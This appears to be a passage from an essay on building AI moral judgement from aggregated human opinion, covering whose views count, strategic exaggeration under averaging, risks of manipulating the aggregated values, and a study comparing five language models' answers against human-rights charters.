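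None of these options is especially strange. Most elections deny standing to children, and about a quarter of humanity is under 15. Future generations and animals can't answer a survey at all. On measurement, Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car could copy how she drives or ask her how people ought to drive, and the two methods would give opposite answers. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future compared with the present. The discount rates ran from −6%, which means valuing the future slightly more, to infinity, which means not valuing it at all, and much of the spread seems to come from differences in method. The US Senate gives equal weight to unequal groups, since every state has two seats whatever its population.

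Baum adds that designers can't hand these choices to the public or to the AI, because even a vote on who may vote needs an existing electorate. In the United States, for example, men voted to let women vote. This weakens but doesn't refute the claim of Jiang and colleagues that collecting judgements in bulk leaves less room for researchers' own values. A researcher who picks weights decides much less than one who writes all the verdicts. If group B's acceptance rate were 80% instead of 30%, every row of the table would be "acceptable". The choices matter in disputed cases, and the number of such cases depends on how much peoples differ.

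Any rule for adding up opinions gives people a reason to tamper with them. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) warns that someone could manipulate a society's values to bias the AI systems that follow them. Small forums would be easy targets. On a typical Scruples post, nine new accounts could outvote all of the original commenters.

### When the majority always wins

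Sampling a minority in proportion to its size doesn't give it proportional influence. Suppose 40% of a population share one view of family duty and everyone else holds the opposite view. If a majority vote sets each label, no label will reflect the minority's view where the two sides disagree, even though the minority makes up 40% of the sample.

Taking account of how strongly people feel seems to offer a solution. Researchers have studied this using data from the Moral Machine, the game about driverless cars. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used more than 18 million choices by 1.3 million players, or about 14 each. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) uses a simplified model with one majority group and one minority group to examine a proposal to infer each player's preferences from such choices and then average them across players.

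An invented example shows what can go wrong. On a scale from −1 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), 60% of people are mildly in favour of some action, at 0.2, and 40% are strongly against it, at −0.8. The average is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−0.8) = −0.2

so the minority gets its way, which seems reasonable given how much more it cares. But members of the majority can change the result by exaggerating. If everyone reports the most extreme view on their side, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the majority wins.

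The 2023 paper finds that averaging is not "strategy-proof", meaning that people can gain by misreporting their preferences. In its model, the majority always prevails when there is a pure-strategy equilibrium, an outcome in which neither group would do better by changing its reports.

One alternative is to pick a person at random and follow their view. Nobody then has a reason to lie, and a 40% minority gets its way about 40% of the time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* attributes fundamental shortcomings to this method too. An obvious one is that one eccentric's view will sometimes decide what a car does.

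The result about exaggeration applies more to open consultations than to existing datasets. People who commented on AITA in 2019 had little reason to think they were training a model, so they had no reason to exaggerate to influence it. That could change if users learned that their votes were setting a chatbot's morals.

### Human rights against world opinion

On average across the places in the World Values Survey, far more people condemn homosexuality than accept it. A model trained on a dataset that matched those opinions would learn to condemn gay people's relationships. Many people who complain that AI is too Western would not want such a model.

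In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether models that are less like WEIRD populations also conflict more with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to five models. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. In a sample of 150 answers, the majority vote matched the final human judgement 91% of the time.

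The table shows the percentage of each model's answers that violated at least one article. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD of the five overall, and BLOOM, an open model trained on 46 languages, was the least.

| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 15.6 |
| ASEAN (Southeast Asia) | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
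| Arab | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 12.3 |
| African | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues report that less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to produce answers that violated human rights. Those figures match the percentage-point gaps between these models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But GPT-3.5 was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4 and did almost exactly as badly as Qwen. GPT-4 may simply have had better training. The study compared five models that differ in many ways, so it can't separate the effect of WEIRD values from the effects of those other differences.

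Some of the violations are also doubtful. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running in elections, and the judging models counted this as a breach of political rights, although the answer only describes what happens and doesn't approve of it. Llama 3 and BLOOM gave a more worrying answer when they agreed that a man who can't father children "is not a real man". Even GPT-3.5 agreed that avoiding pregnancy is a woman's responsibility, so a model can be close to WEIRD populations on average and still give answers like these.

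The study is therefore weak evidence about models, but its underlying argument doesn't depend on them. If people have rights that a majority may not vote away, a dataset that matches majority opinion will sometimes be wrong, no matter how good the sample is.

Rights charters, like a forum's majority view, reflect the values of the particular people who produced them. The United Nations had only 58 members in 1948, when it adopted the Universal Declaration, and most of Africa was still under colonial rule. The later regional charters have different emphases. According to Zhou and colleagues, the African charter gives priority to collective rights, while the Southeast Asian and Arab ones put more weight on state sovereignty and local values.

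Zhou and colleagues answer that the charters agree on fundamentals such as dignity and equality, and that the models' results were similar under all of them. GPT-4 did have the fewest violations under every charter, but the comparison that matters most here, between the most and the least WEIRD model, changed with the charter. BLOOM was the worst of the five models under the Universal Declaration but the second best under the Arab and African charters, while GPT-3.5 went from second best to worst under the Southeast Asian one.

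Charters still have an advantage over scraped verdicts that doesn't depend on who wrote them. Governments negotiated them and published the text, so people can find the article they object to and argue against it. Talat and colleagues found that Delphi lacked this right to contest. A developer who lets a charter overrule majority opinion should name the charter, because the choice can change which models look acceptable.
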